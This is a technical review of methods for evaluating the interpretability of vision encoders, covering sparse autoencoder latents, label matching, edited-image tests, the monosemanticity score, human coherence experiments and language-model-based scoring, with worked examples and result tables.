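To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues filtered the images to remove one kind of depth cue at a time and recorded which latents changed. They found three groups of latents, which responded to converging perspective lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to sudden changes in fine detail. Some latents responded to a mixture of these cues.

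Other latents encode properties that a vocabulary of objects and textures would miss. Hundreds fire only on the registers and seem to respond to properties of the whole scene, such as motion blur, lighting or lens distortion. Three fire throughout the dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image.

Most of these names come from looking at the images and patches where a latent fires, not from scoring the latent against labels. The "Elsewhere" and depth results are more convincing than the rest because masking and filtering tests support them.

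### Concepts as regions

Several of these findings conflict with the idea that concept directions are nearly perpendicular. Many latents cluster together, and some pairs point in almost opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Fel and colleagues therefore propose that a vector is a sum of several mixtures. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, and moving far enough in one direction would leave that region.

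The design of a transformer makes this plausible. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, so the output lies inside the convex hull of those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. First, a straight line between two patch vectors quickly leaves the area where real vectors lie, while a path through neighbouring vectors stays close to it. Second, describing every patch of an image as a weighted average of only ten landmarks gives a lower error than the sparse autoencoder does. Third, the landmarks form groups that tend to be active together.

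They call this evidence preliminary, and it is compatible with other explanations. The straight-line result would hold for almost any curved surface. The ten landmarks are also specific to each image, while the autoencoder has to use the same 32,000 directions for every image.

If concepts are regions of the representation space, an autoencoder may need several latents to cover one concept. This split would then partly reflect the encoder's geometry, and better training might not fix it.

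### Matching latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues score latents against human-assigned labels. They treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires if its activation is above 0, and compute its F1 score for each concept. The simplest version matches each concept to the latent with the highest F1 for that concept.

That version fails if two latents share a concept. Suppose an attribute is present in images 1–4. Latent A fires on images 1 and 2, and latent B fires on 3, 4 and 5.

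| Detector | Fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |

To find such combinations, Klotz and colleagues use a procedure they call fully-binary matching pursuit:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the images with the attribute. Here it is A.
2. Remove the images it has covered, which leaves 3 and 4.
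3. Pick the latent that best matches the remaining images. This is B, with an F1 of 0.8 on them.
4. Keep the new latent if the combination has a higher F1 on the original labels. Here F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.89, so B stays.
5. Repeat until F1 stops rising or the combination reaches a fixed size, usually three latents.

The combination fires if any of its latents fires. (The paper's formula for the final score prints "and" where its algorithm uses "or". With "and", the example would score 0, because A and B never fire on the same image.)

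Klotz and colleagues recommend picking latents by F₀.₅ rather than F1 because it gives more weight to precision. Later latents can cover images that the first one missed, but they can't remove its false positives. Taking the latents with the highest individual F1 works badly because they tend to be redundant. For a Matryoshka autoencoder with 2,048 latents, trained on CLIP's vectors for COCO, combinations of ten latents chosen this way scored 0.16 above the untrained baseline, compared with 0.40 for matching pursuit.

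A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches an attribute by chance, so the scores need a baseline. Klotz and colleagues repeat the matching with an autoencoder whose weights are random, average each autoencoder's scores over all attributes, and subtract the random autoencoder's average from the trained one's. Both autoencoders receive vectors from the trained vision encoder, so the difference measures only what training the autoencoder added. Measuring how much the vision encoder learned would require a comparison with an untrained encoder. It is also safer to pick the latents on one set of images and compute F1 on another.

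### Editing one attribute at a time

A latent can match "striped belly" because it responds to a species that has one. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For birds, they used an image generator to change one property of a CUB photograph, such as the breast pattern, while aiming to keep the bird's pose and background the same. For COCO scenes, they used it to remove one kind of object. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes.

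For each pair, they look at the latents matched to the attribute that was added and at those matched to the attribute that was removed. The change for a group of latents is 1 if it starts firing after the edit, −1 if it stops, and 0 otherwise. The score, which they call TAPAScore, is:

average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose 100 edits turn solid bellies into striped ones. The "striped" latents switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, for an average change of 0.35. The "solid" latents switch off in 30 and on in 10, for an average change of −0.20. The score is the difference, 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, because scene edits remove objects and never add them, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

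Latents might also respond to any edit at all. Klotz and colleagues checked how often the latents for unedited attributes switched on or off, and found average rates of 0.21 for birds and 0.12 for scenes. They consider these rates low, but about one in five latents for unedited bird attributes still changed.

The edited images are imperfect too. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed. Klotz and colleagues also trained a classifier on real bird images, and its F1 was 0.42 on edited images, compared with 0.58 on real ones. A latent may therefore fail to respond because the edit was unconvincing.

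### Results for CLIP and DINOv2

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on the class tokens of a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model. The table shows how the bird results changed with dictionary size. "Match" is the score above the untrained baseline, and "edits" is the response to edited images.

| Autoencoder | CLIP: match | CLIP: edits | DINOv2: match | DINOv2: edits |
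|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Closely follows the match | Best at 512 | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Closely follows the match | Best at 256, with a partial recovery at large sizes | Best at the largest sizes |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Best at 2,048 | Best at 256–512, then a milder fall |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Fairly stable | Best at 4,096 | Best at 256–512, then a moderate fall |

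For CLIP, the matched latents scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors. No small group of latents therefore captures much of the information about a bird's attributes that a linear probe can recover from the vectors. Combinations of latents always scored higher than single latents, and the gap was larger for DINOv2, where single latents scored low at every size.

The TopK results for CLIP show most clearly why labels alone are not enough. As the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, their match with the labels improved but their response to edits fell sharply, probably because the latents became narrower. A latent that fires for one striped species will match "striped" on ordinary photographs, but it won't respond when an edit adds stripes to a bird of another species.

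On COCO scenes with CLIP, the match improved up to about 512–1,024 latents and then levelled off. The response to edits got worse beyond that range for TopK and BatchTopK, but only at 4,096 latents for JumpReLU. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 latents but had lower scores overall. With DINOv2, the matches looked similar, except that JumpReLU found almost nothing with 128 or 256 latents. The response to edits declined only mildly at the largest sizes.

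Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is sensible for datasets like theirs but may not apply to larger ones. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka reconstructed new birds less accurately as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. Fel and colleagues had over a million images and 261 vectors from each, so their 32,000 latents are not necessarily too many. The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 is also hard to interpret, because they differ in both size and training.

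### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues introduced the monosemanticity score, which measures whether a second encoder, usually DINOv2, gives similar embeddings to the images that activate a latent. The score doesn't require labels or edited images, which take a lot of work to produce.

Let aₙ be the latent's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between the second encoder's vectors for images n and m. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by the activations:

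MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

(Pach and colleagues print a version that divides by the number of pairs, which would push the score of any rarely active latent towards 0. Grandien and colleagues print the weighted average.)

Suppose a latent's activations on three images are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first two images have a similarity of 0.8, and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 0.2. The weights are 0.5 for each pair that includes the first image and 0.25 for the other pair, so the score is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 1.25 = 0.44.

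Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on one thing. Their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. In CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best latent of a BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.57–0.73 when the autoencoder had as many latents as there were units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

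Much of that gap may come from sparsity. For example, a unit might have an activation of 1 for 10 koala images and about 0.4 for 990 other images. If the koala images have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and all other pairs have 0.01, the unit scores 0.01, because pairs that include other images get nearly all the weight. Setting the 0.4s to 0 raises the score to 0.8, even though the unit already ranked the koalas first. A sparse autoencoder produces zeros by design, so it could raise the score even if its latents were meaningless.

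This fits what Klotz and colleagues found when they compared autoencoders trained on CLIP with an untrained one and with random activations. The average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for all three. The matching scores that Klotz and colleagues developed were clearly lower for the untrained and random versions, and the response to edits fell almost to zero. Pach and colleagues designed the monosemanticity score for single latents, so averaging it over a whole dictionary is a slightly unfair test, but other interpretability scores can also disagree with each other.

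The score also tends to be higher for narrower concepts. Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet's class hierarchy, treating each class as a latent that fires on all of its members and nothing else. The narrower class scored higher than the broader one above it in 94% of cases. A perfect latent for "striped" would probably score low, because zebras, shirts and flags don't look much alike.

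An untrained autoencoder is also an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models but kept part of each one random, for example by freezing the first layer or by keeping every direction near its random starting point, which still let each one turn by up to 37°. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts through the latents, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Klotz and colleagues didn't include a partly random baseline, so we don't know whether their scores on images would pass this stricter test.

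### Changing a latent and looking at the image

Klotz and colleagues edit the image and observe how the latent's activation changes. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) instead edit the latent and observe how the image changes, using DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They multiply one latent's activation zⱼ by a factor γ, which changes a patch's vector from x to x + (γ − 1)zⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the latent's direction. Adding only this change to the original vector keeps out the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A separate network then turns the edited vectors into an image.

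When the images that activate a latent have several things in common, changing the latent and seeing how the image changes can help show which of them it encodes. In one case, the images that activated a latent most strongly showed pale-tailed birds, often in flight or with their tails spread. Increasing the latent turned the tail feathers white, which suggests that it encodes their colour and not the pose.

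To measure the benefit, they asked a language model that can view images which of two new photographs would activate a latent more. For DINOv3 latents on a set of bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the most activating images and 73.0% after also seeing images with low activations. Adding the reconstructed pictures raised this to 74.8%. The reconstructions improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, each time by less than 2 percentage points. Much of the benefit came from the low-activation images, which are far easier to produce than the reconstructions.

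The control is also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues monitored single patch latents after an intervention, the latents moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. An unexpected change in the picture may therefore reflect the method more than the latent.

Changing a latent can also show whether another model uses it. Pach and colleagues changed single latents in CLIP's vectors before passing the vectors to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. This could make LLaVA mention a concept that wasn't in the image, or leave out one that was.

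### Split concepts and general latents with gaps

A concept can be split across many latents. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents for each CUB attribute in one autoencoder trained on CLIP, half the attributes used five or fewer, and a few used more than ten. They suggest that the autoencoder hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

A general latent can also fail to fire on some examples of its concept, which researchers call absorption. Suppose "bird" and "chicken" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a photograph of a chicken is the sum of the two. If a separate latent for each direction fires at 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the vector equally well with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "chicken" latent that includes the bird direction and a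 "bird" latent that doesn't fire on chickens. With TopK, this also frees one of the K places.

If 200 of 1,000 birds are chickens, a "bird" latent that misses the chickens but is otherwise perfect has a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.89. Adding the "chicken" latent fixes the score. The missed chickens are a bigger problem if someone uses the "bird" latent alone to decide whether an image contains a bird.

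Grandien and colleagues studied how general and specific latents relate. They linked a specific latent to a general one if at least 90% of the specific latent's activation occurred on images where the general one also fired. The table shows averages over three training runs, for dictionaries of 6,144 latents:

| Autoencoder | CLIP: latents in a hierarchy | CLIP: at the third level or deeper | DINOv2: latents in a hierarchy | DINOv2: at the third level or deeper |
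|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 833 | 102 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 428 | 0 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active latents | 3,341 | 1,147 | 1,976 | 315 |

Most hierarchies have only two levels, except in the Matryoshka version that reconstructs each vector several times with different values of K. In CLIP, this version produced a sensible group of birds in which "chicken" divides further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also put swimming pools and billiard tables under one latent for "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions. Another design requires 16 specific latents under each general one, but many of the specific latents had no recognisable meaning.

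A missing link doesn't show that the encoder treats two concepts as unrelated. The 90% rule excludes any pair with a large gap, so a "bird" latent that never fires for chickens would have no link to "chicken". Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form of absorption among the linked pairs. In every type of autoencoder, many groups had a general latent that got weaker as the specific ones got stronger. This would mislead an evaluator who reads the "bird" latent's activation as a measure of how bird-like an image is.

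### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Fel and colleagues consider this a persistent problem. To reduce it, they require each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real vectors, which keeps the directions out of parts of the space where no image's vector falls.

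Similar summary statistics don't show that two runs learned the same concepts, because two dictionaries could have the same number of linked latents but link different concepts. Grandien and colleagues found that this number varied by only about 2% between runs of their TopK dictionaries for CLIP, and they take this as a sign that the hierarchies are robust. Comparing the latents themselves would be a better check.

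*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to follow latents through the layers and training stages of one vision transformer. The first applies the same autoencoder to vectors from two layers or stages and correlates each latent's activations across images. A low correlation may mean that the feature has disappeared, but it can also mean that the feature has rotated or split. The second trains a separate autoencoder on each set of vectors and matches each latent to the one in the other autoencoder with the most similar activations. This allows for rotation, but it works only if both autoencoders found the feature. The paper uses whichever correlation is higher.

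The second method also works for repeated autoencoder runs on one frozen encoder, where the result is easier to interpret. The encoder's vectors are identical in every run, so if a "striped" latent appears in one run and has no counterpart in the next, the difference must come from the autoencoders. An evaluator should train at least three autoencoders and report how many contain the concept.

### When no latent matches a concept

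If no latent matches "striped", the encoder may not represent stripes, or the autoencoder may have missed them. Linear probes help to tell these apart. The evaluator trains one on the original vectors and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions, with the usual controls:

| Probe on the original vectors | Probe on the reconstructions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The concept is spread over many latents |
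| Succeeds | Fails | The autoencoder discarded the concept |
| Fails | Fails | A linear classifier can't read the concept from this encoder |

The second case is most likely for rare concepts. Klotz and colleagues found no good latent for purple underparts, which very few birds in CUB have, and they attribute this to the lack of examples. Training the autoencoder on more images with the concept may solve this without changing the encoder.

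The labels may also be too specific or wrong even when the autoencoder's latents are fine. In the same study, the latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts, so they seemed to encode the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", one of the top images showed stripes but was not labelled as striped.

Sometimes a latent matches a concept but the linear probe for that concept fails. With ReLU, a latent fires whenever a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so a single latent is a linear classifier. If it detects stripes well, a good linear probe for stripes must exist, and the failed probe probably didn't train properly. But a combination of latents may succeed where even the best linear probe fails, because three latents joined by "or" can pick out three separate groups of images that no single linear classifier could.

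## Testing whether people, or language models, can recognise the concept

A cluster or a latent can follow a clear concept that is missing from every list of labels. People may still recognise it, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 participants looked at images that activate a sparse autoencoder's latents and rated whether each latent was interpretable with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Such ratings have no right answer, so they can't distinguish someone who has found the real pattern from someone who sees one that isn't there.

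In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) proposed testing whether people can recognise a concept. Two of them also co-authored the work on reverse probing, which followed two years later.

### Choosing the image that belongs

A participant sees ten images from a cluster, then two new ones, one of which comes from the same cluster. The participant picks the new image that fits better, and the cluster's coherence is the share of correct choices. Guessing gives 50%. If people either recognise the cluster or guess, a coherence of 94% means they recognised it in 88% of trials, and 60% means they recognised it in 20%.

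The wrong image can be a random negative, from anywhere outside the cluster, or a hard negative, from the other cluster whose average vector is closest to this one's.

In a second version of the test, a short description replaces the ten examples. The share of correct choices is the cluster's describability. People wrote one set of descriptions. A program produced another by captioning every image and then choosing, for each cluster, the caption most like the cluster's other captions and least like those of other clusters.

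Laina and colleagues tested two encoders, each with 3,000 clusters. SeLa learns its own clusters during training, and for MoCo-v1 they used k-means. They grouped the clusters by purity:

purity = 1 − H(ImageNet labels in the cluster) / log(number of ImageNet labels)

A cluster split evenly between two classes has a purity of 0.90, and one split evenly among 45 classes has a purity of 0.45, so purity here is not the share of images with the most common label.

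The table shows the percentage of correct choices for SeLa. Each score covers ten clusters and 600 answers, except in the last row, which covers 20 ImageNet classes and uses the class names as descriptions.

| Purity | Examples, random negatives | Examples, hard negatives | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 | 93.3 |
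| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0 | – | 95.6 | – |

Both encoders are long out of date, but the first column still matters for anyone who scores clusters against labels. For clusters with a purity of only 0.4–0.5, people chose the right image 94.2% of the time for SeLa and 93.8% for MoCo, compared with 99.0% for ImageNet's own classes. So a cluster can match the labels badly and still make sense to people. For example, one SeLa cluster showed babies, but its most common ImageNet label was "bassinet".

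The two encoders' clusters also agreed more with each other than with ImageNet's classes. The adjusted mutual information (× 100) was 44.0 between SeLa and MoCo, compared with 40.7 and 37.3 between the individual encoders and ImageNet. The two sets of clusters seem to share some groups that ImageNet has no label for.

### How little a correct choice can require

When negatives are chosen at random, participants can often succeed by noticing the background. Suppose a cluster shows horses on grass, and a participant notices only the grass. If 10% of other images show grass, the participant is right in the 90% of trials where the negative has no grass, and guesses correctly in half of the rest. Coherence is then 95%, even though the participant never recognised the horses.

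An automatic check by Laina and colleagues also shows how lenient a two-way choice is. They searched the web for images using each SeLa cluster's automatic description, then ran the results through the encoder. Given one image found with the right description and one found with another cluster's, the encoder ranked the right one higher 91% of the time. But it put the image in exactly the right cluster only 8% of the time. That is still far above chance with 3,000 clusters, and an exact match is harder because many clusters are near-duplicates.

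Hard negatives, by contrast, make the test too difficult. With them, scores fell to between 55% and 75% for every group of clusters, for both MoCo and SeLa. This is partly because there are 3,000 clusters, three times the number of ImageNet classes, so the nearest cluster often shows the same thing. Laina and colleagues warn that this score alone is a poor guide to coherence. If two clusters both show zebras in a field, people can't tell them apart, even though "zebra" is a good concept.

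A fairer test would probably use wrong images that are moderately similar to those in the cluster. For the horse cluster, these could show other animals on grass, so that people couldn't rely on the background but wouldn't have to tell two groups of horses apart.

### When people can see a concept but not describe it

Descriptions usually did slightly worse than examples. For the purer SeLa clusters, the gap was at most about 3 points. ImageNet's classes showed a gap of 3.4 points even though each class has a name, perhaps because some of the names are obscure or misleading ("admiral" is a butterfly). So a gap of this size is not a sign that a cluster is hard to describe.

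For MoCo's least pure clusters, people were right 89.8% of the time with examples and 78.3% with human descriptions, so they could see something in the images that the words didn't convey. For SeLa's least pure clusters, people did better with descriptions (84.2%) than with examples (71.8%). Many of the impure clusters contain blurry or grainy photographs, and the description "low quality photo" explains such a cluster better than ten blurry photographs of different things.

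A low describability score can mean that the concept is hard to put into words or that someone wrote a bad description. To separate the two, an evaluator could collect descriptions from several people and test the best one.

Automatic descriptions are particularly unreliable for materials and shapes. People might easily recognise a cluster that seemed to show felt and another that showed black circles, but the program described them as "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee". Laina and colleagues blame the captioning model's training data, which mostly describe objects and rarely mention textures or patterns. An accurate description can also fail to distinguish one cluster from another. The program described 21 SeLa clusters as "dogs playing in the grass".

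### Single units in nine networks

The same kind of test works for single units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. In another condition, synthetic images optimised for the unit replaced the example photographs.

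More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. They included convolutional networks and transformers, and one was trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network.

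People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network when they were shown photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practical benefit from larger models, more data, newer architectures or different training schemes. None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The one partial exception was the adversarially trained network, whose synthetic images helped people more than those for an ordinary ResNet-50, though still less than photographs did.

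None of the nine networks learned from images alone, so the study can't show whether self-supervised units are harder to understand. Its scores also describe only the extremes of each unit's behaviour, because the new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. People had learned what the images that activate a unit most strongly look like, but not what the unit responds to in general.

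Showing people the least activating images can also help them choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects. If those images all show corn, for instance, a participant can rule out a new picture of corn. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the networks but replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking. These images give almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

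In the original test, the ResNet-50 beat the transformer by 83% to 80%. Against these new baselines, the transformer is ahead, scoring about 27 points above its baseline compared with about 23 for the ResNet-50. Differences of a few points between networks are therefore not meaningful. The control gives no evidence that scale helped after all, but it covers only two of the nine networks.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

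Human tests are too expensive to run on every unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an automatic index of interpretability and judged it against human choices. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used a model in place of the participants in the same two-choice test.

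The model is DreamSim, which scores how similar two images look and was tuned on human judgments. Let s be a new image's average similarity to a set of examples. For each of the two new images, the method computes:

Δ = s(image, most activating examples) − s(image, least activating examples)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then:

p = σ(α · (Δ for the strongly activating image − Δ for the weakly activating image))

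The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such trials. The constant α sets how far p moves from 0.5 for a given difference in Δ. The paper gives it as 0.16, but multiplying cosine similarities by 0.16 can't produce a score above about 0.65, and the published scores reach 0.99. Presumably the code divides by 0.16. In that case, if Δ is 0.2 for the strong image and −0.1 for the weak one, p is σ(0.3/0.16) = 0.87.

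The score agrees well with human answers. On the units from the 2023 study, the correlation was 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for the networks' averages. Noise in the human answers limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and a test with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

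They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored barely above chance. In a small exploratory test, the latents of two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better than the original units.

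Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its score was above chance before training began, apparently because many random units respond to colour. The score jumped to around 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while the network's accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

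The score has the same faults as the test it imitates, including the reliance on extreme images and the clues from the least activating ones. The above-chance result for an untrained network also means that a unit can do well without having learned anything. All 835 networks had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, so the results don't apply directly to a frozen self-supervised encoder.

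### Pointing and describing with DINOv2 and DINOv3

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that people can't answer by eliminating a wrong image, and used them on latents from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a latent, with heatmaps showing where it activates, and one synthetic image. In the first test, they clicked where they thought the latent would activate in a new photograph. In the second, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

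The click scores below are medians on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the latent's strongest point. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

| Encoder | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
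| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but they were worst at predicting where those latents fire and agreed least about what the latents mean. This is a good reason not to rely on ratings of how interpretable something seems.

The networks trained with labels did best, but they may have had an advantage. The test images came from ImageNet, whose labels those networks had learned, and Colin and colleagues chose the latents that mattered most to an ImageNet classifier. Latents for materials or lighting might have given a different ranking.

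Latents that fire in a small area of the image were much easier to understand. Across the six encoders, the correlation between how local the latents were and the click score was 0.91. That may explain why DINOv3 did better than DINOv2, since DINOv3's training includes a loss meant to preserve local detail. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the click score and ImageNet accuracy (the estimate was −0.48), but six encoders are too few to rule one out.

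### Letting a language model guess the concept

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, replaced the participants with a language model that never sees the images. They adapted the method from research on language models, where it is known as the autointerpretability score:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's patch vectors.
2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
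3. Find the ten images that activate a latent most. Give the language model the captions from five of them, together with the latent's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. It replies with one sentence naming the common concept.
4. Give the language model that sentence and the captions from the other five images, mixed with five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells.
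5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

For one latent, the language model proposed green vegetation and scored a seemingly convincing 0.76, even though one of the cells it was shown in step 3 contained only blue sky and clouds, and the latent's activation there was 6.

A partly wrong explanation can score well because half the test images are random. Suppose a latent's activation is 5 in every cell of the strongly activating images and 1 in every cell of the random ones. If the language model predicts 9 for the first group and 0 for the second, the correlation is 1, even though the model has only distinguished the two groups of images. With bird photographs, a shared background may be enough to distinguish them.

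### How far the language model agrees with people

Chiaburu and colleagues gave the same task to people, who saw the images instead of captions and used a scale from 0 to 2. After removing participants with vague explanations, they had 16 people, two latents and 20 images. Six of the images had no activation anywhere, so a correlation couldn't be computed for them. Over the other 14, the correlation between the language model's scores and people's scores was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

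This interval spans very weak to very close agreement, and it is probably too narrow, because the 14 images come from only two latents. Both latents also had obvious meanings, branches and water. The language model did better than the average participant on both (0.66 against 0.51, and 0.88 against 0.63). The study would need many more latents, including some that make no sense, to test whether the score ranks them as people would.

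A control experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues gives firmer support. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score for 100 latents from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score does depend on what the captions say. Shuffling them only within each image would be a useful further test. The language model could then still tell which images contain the concept but not where it appears, so any remaining score would come from telling images apart.

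The score also depends on the language model. For the same encoder, autoencoder and photographs, it ranged from 0.20 with a model of 2 billion parameters to 0.35 with one of 12 billion. It was 0.33 with a model of 26 billion, so a larger model doesn't always produce a higher score.

### Results for DINOv2

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of autoencoder on a small DINOv2 model, each with 12,288 latents. The third kind, matching pursuit, picks one latent at a time and subtracts what that latent explains before picking the next. The table shows the average score on three sets of images:

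| Autoencoder | Active latents per patch | CUB birds | 100 ImageNet classes | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 6,150 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

All nine autoencoders explained more than 90% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good score. But the first two are hardly sparse, because DINOv2 describes each patch with only 384 numbers here and these autoencoders use thousands of latents to re-encode them. Colin and colleagues allowed 38 latents. The low TopK scores may reflect this setting more than they reflect TopK or DINOv2.

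The choice of autoencoder matters far more than the choice of encoder. Averaged over all autoencoders and datasets, DINOv2 scores 0.26, SigLIP 0.23 and an ordinary vision transformer 0.19. Colin and colleagues found nearly the reverse order with people, with DINOv2 last and the transformers trained with labels first. The two studies used different autoencoders and different tasks, so we can't tell which ranking is closer to the truth, or whether there is a single true ranking.

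### Whether the common scores agree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their language-model score with six others across 27 combinations of encoder, autoencoder and dataset. These were reconstruction quality, the share of active latents, how far the latents' directions lie from real vectors, the highest similarity between any two directions, how many pairs of latents ever fire together, and the monosemanticity score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and none of these pairs included the monosemanticity score or the language-model score. They conclude that no single score is enough to show that latents are interpretable.

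Only the monosemanticity score and the language-model score are meant to measure interpretability directly. The correlation between their published averages is about −0.33, so if anything, one tends to be lower when the other is higher.

However, this may be largely due to the version of the monosemanticity score that Chiaburu and colleagues used, which divides by the number of image pairs and so penalises latents that rarely fire. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the ReLU autoencoder has the highest monosemanticity score, followed by TopK and then matching pursuit, which is also their order by number of active latents. The same formula could explain why DINOv2's original units scored higher than the latents on monosemanticity (0.06 against 0.05 in the last layer) but lower on the language-model score (0.28 against 0.35).

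The comparison also uses averages over many latents, so two scores could rank different autoencoders as best and still rank the same latents within each one as clearest. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a better check on their automatic score by comparing it with human answers unit by unit.

### What to do about a low score

A low language-model score has several possible causes. The latent may have no clear meaning, the captions may have left out the relevant detail, the grid may have cut an object into unrecognisable pieces, or the language model may have guessed badly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes. Captions are likely to be the main problem for textures and materials, as they were for the felt and black-circle clusters in 2020.

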